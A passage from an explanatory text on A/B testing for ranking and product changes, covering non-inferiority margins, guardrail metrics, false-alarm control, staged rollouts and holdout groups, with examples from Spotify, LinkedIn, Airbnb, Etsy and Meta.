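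New teams at Spotify often begin with inferiority tests, which need no margin, and almost all move to non-inferiority tests within a year. Schultzberg thinks the main benefit is that choosing a margin forces a team to discuss how much of one metric it would give up for another.

The margin should also influence the search before the launch test, because a search tends to end close to a limit. With a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, a policy that truly reduces time spent by 0.9% has only about a 13% chance of passing a test with a 1% margin. To pass 80% of the time, the true reduction must be about 0.5% or less, so a team planning such a test should search with a limit of about 0.5%.

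Spotify combines several tests into one recommendation. Under the rule that Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out, a team should launch a change only if:

1. at least one metric that it hoped to improve has significantly improved;
2. every guardrail metric passes its non-inferiority test;
3. no metric has significantly worsened;
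4. the experiment passes quality checks, such as whether each arm has the expected number of users.

In a large experiment, the third condition can block a launch even when the loss is within the margin. In the last row of the table, the loss is well within the 1% that the team had agreed to accept, but the change would fail the rule because the loss is detectable. A team that had deliberately traded some time spent for more comments would have to override the rule to launch.

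### False alarms and missed launches

Testing many metrics for harm produces false alarms. Suppose a policy affects none of 20 metrics, and the team tests each independently at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Testing each metric at the 0.25% level reduces that chance to about 5%, but makes real harm harder to detect. With a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, the chance of detecting a true 1% loss drops from 64% to 21%.

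LinkedIn compromises by setting thresholds according to each metric's importance. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, describe a system that watches more than 100 metrics per experiment. It applies the usual 5% significance level to the few that matter most. For the others, it controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false, at 10%. With 100 metrics, a single bad result then blocks a launch only if its p-value is below 0.001. The threshold loosens if many metrics move at once, so the tenth-smallest p-value only has to be below 0.01.

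Non-inferiority tests have the opposite problem. A policy must pass every guardrail, so adding guardrails makes a harmless policy more likely to fail. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only an 11% chance of passing them all. Schultzberg and colleagues prove that the significance level needs no correction, because extra guardrails give a harmful policy no extra chance to launch. To keep the overall chance of a correct launch at 80%, they divide the permitted 20% chance of failure by the number of guardrails plus one. With ten guardrails, each test then needs about a 98% chance of passing a harmless policy, which takes roughly 2.3 times as many users as an 80% chance.

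A long list of guardrails therefore has a price, and a company has to decide what an alarm should lead to. At Spotify, guardrails trigger rollbacks in 42% of experiments, according to Schultzberg. InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021) describes a system in which an alarm leads to a discussion between the affected teams. An experiment raises one if it does any of the following:

- lowers a metric by more than a set threshold;
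- has a standard error above a chosen fraction of that threshold, such as 0.8;
- significantly lowers an especially sensitive metric, such as revenue, by any amount.

With a standard error of 0.8 times the threshold, a harmless change has about an 11% chance of crossing the threshold by luck, and a change that worsens the metric by twice the threshold has the same chance of not crossing it. Airbnb's system flags about 25 experiments a month, and the teams stop about five of them. The other 20 or so may have been false alarms, or real losses that the teams judged worth accepting.

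### Widening a launch in stages

Most platforms don't wait for a full test before looking for serious harm. They start with a small group and widen the launch in steps. At LinkedIn the steps are 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of users. Before each step, the system calculates

risk = |δ| × r × q.

The risk to a metric at each launch step is |δ| × r × q, where δ is the relative change in the metric among affected users, r is the share of users the change affects and q is the share of traffic at the next step. Suppose a policy lowers sessions by 4% among the half of users it affects. The risk at 10% of traffic is 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.2%, and at 25% it is 0.5%. If the metric's owners tolerate 0.3%, the launch can grow to 10% but not to 25%. The system sets minimum values for r and q, so a change that greatly worsens the metric for a tiny group still counts as risky.

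The early steps are designed to catch large harm quickly. If the data are inconclusive after seven days, the system recommends the next step anyway. This would be a poor rule for a final decision, because it allows a launch to proceed on inconclusive data, but the launch then stays at 50% for at least a week so that the team can measure it properly. Measurements are most precise when the arms are equal in size, and the variance at 50% is about a fifth of what it is at 5%.

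Keeping a new policy on a small share of traffic for longer can be riskier than briefly giving it a larger share. If a policy reduces revenue by 1%, running it on 10% of traffic for two weeks loses 1.4% of a day's revenue, and Xu and colleagues say that such a test is still too small to detect the loss. Running it on 50% of traffic for two days loses only 1% of a day's revenue and is enough to detect the loss.

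Xu and colleagues replayed 484 past experiments through their system. It stopped 29% of them before the 50% step, and the rest reached it in a median of 12 days, about half the time they had originally taken. All these experiments had run at 50% for at least a week, so the sample probably leaves out the worst failures, which engineers would have stopped earlier. Some of the 29% may have been successes, because the formula ignores the direction of a change. New ranking weights are meant to move metrics, so when the system stops an experiment that tests them, people need to check why.

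Crashes and other major faults need a faster response. *How Airbnb safeguards changes in production*, by Lin, Ramasamy and colleagues, describes near-real-time monitoring that covers the first 24 hours of an experiment, after which teams rely on fuller results.

A team can roll back at once if even the favourable end of the uncertainty range breaks an ordinary limit. Suppose the limit is a 1% fall and the standard error is 0.3 points. If the measured fall is 1.8%, the favourable end is 1.3%, so the team should restore the old weights. If the measured fall is 1.2%, the range is 0.7% to 1.7%, which includes the limit, so the team has to compare the harm of another week's testing with the risk of discarding a good policy. The threshold for daily users should be lower at first, because the effect builds up slowly.

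Engineers can restore the old weights within hours, but the feed may not return to what it was. If the models have trained for a month on behaviour under the new policy, the old weights now multiply different predictions, so the team should check again that the metrics are within their limits.

### Small losses that add up

A series of launches can do serious harm even if every one passes its tests. Fifty launches that each reduce time spent by 0.1% would together reduce it by 4.9% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰), even though each loss is within a 1% margin. An inferiority test wouldn't help much, because with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points it would detect a 0.1% loss only about a quarter of the time.

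Adding up the test results doesn't give a reliable estimate of the launches' total effect, because launches can interact. Etsy's *Understanding the collective impact of experiments* gives the example of two teams trying to catch shoppers' attention, one by turning the navigation bar orange and the other by turning the shopping-cart icon orange. Each change might work alone, but together they hide the cart icon. Luck in the original tests also tends to make the sum of the reported gains too large.

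A *holdout* measures the total directly, by keeping a group of users on the old version while everyone else gets the new launches. Etsy runs one each quarter:

1. Exclude 8% of traffic from all experiments.
2. Test changes on the other 92% and launch the successful ones there.
3. At the end of the quarter, give a random half of the holdout all the new changes at once.
4. Compare the two halves for several weeks.

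Both halves of the holdout have spent the quarter on the old version, so the difference between them comes from the combined changes and chance. But the half that gets the changes has them for only a few weeks. Comparing the holdout with people who have had each change since it launched would show more of any effect that takes months to develop.

Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?* gives 1–5% of users as the usual holdout size. On a service with 10 million users, a 2% holdout has 200,000 people. If activity varies between users as much as engagement does at LinkedIn, the standard error is about 0.27%. The holdout couldn't detect a single loss of 0.1%, but it could detect a total loss of 4.9%, which is about 18 standard errors. Spotify reports that its holdouts have revealed negative combined effects from launches that had each tested well, but it gives no figures.

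Some holdouts last for years. Twitter put a group of users on a chronological feed in 2016, and a 2022 paper cited in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* found that the group saw about 38% fewer posts a day. That gap reflects everything in Twitter's ranking, including its quality filters, so we can't tell from it which parts helped.

The same difficulty arises after a series of fifty launches, because a holdout can show a 4.9% loss without showing which launches caused it. Separate holdouts for each part of the product would narrow the search, but each would have fewer users. Etsy finds its results noisy because many launches have no measurable effect and dilute the effects of those that do.

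Like a viewer test, a holdout can miss a fall in creators' posting, because the fall affects both groups. The old weights may also rely on models that now learn mostly from users outside the holdout, so the holdout may not reproduce the old feed exactly.

Running a holdout also takes work. Engineers have to keep two versions of the code working, and at Etsy every team has to fit its experiments to the holdout's calendar. Some changes can't exist in two versions for a whole quarter, so Etsy gives them to everyone. According to Xu and colleagues, people learned nothing from most long-term holdouts at LinkedIn, so LinkedIn recommends them only for answering a specific question.

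People in a holdout also go without improvements, which matters most when those improvements protect them. Facebook left some users without several of its quality terms for two years, which exposed them to more clickbait. Meta also measures its enforcement by delaying the removal of a small sample of posts that break its rules. According to Meta's *Integrity holdouts*, the delay lasts no more than seven days and never applies to severe violations, such as images of child exploitation.
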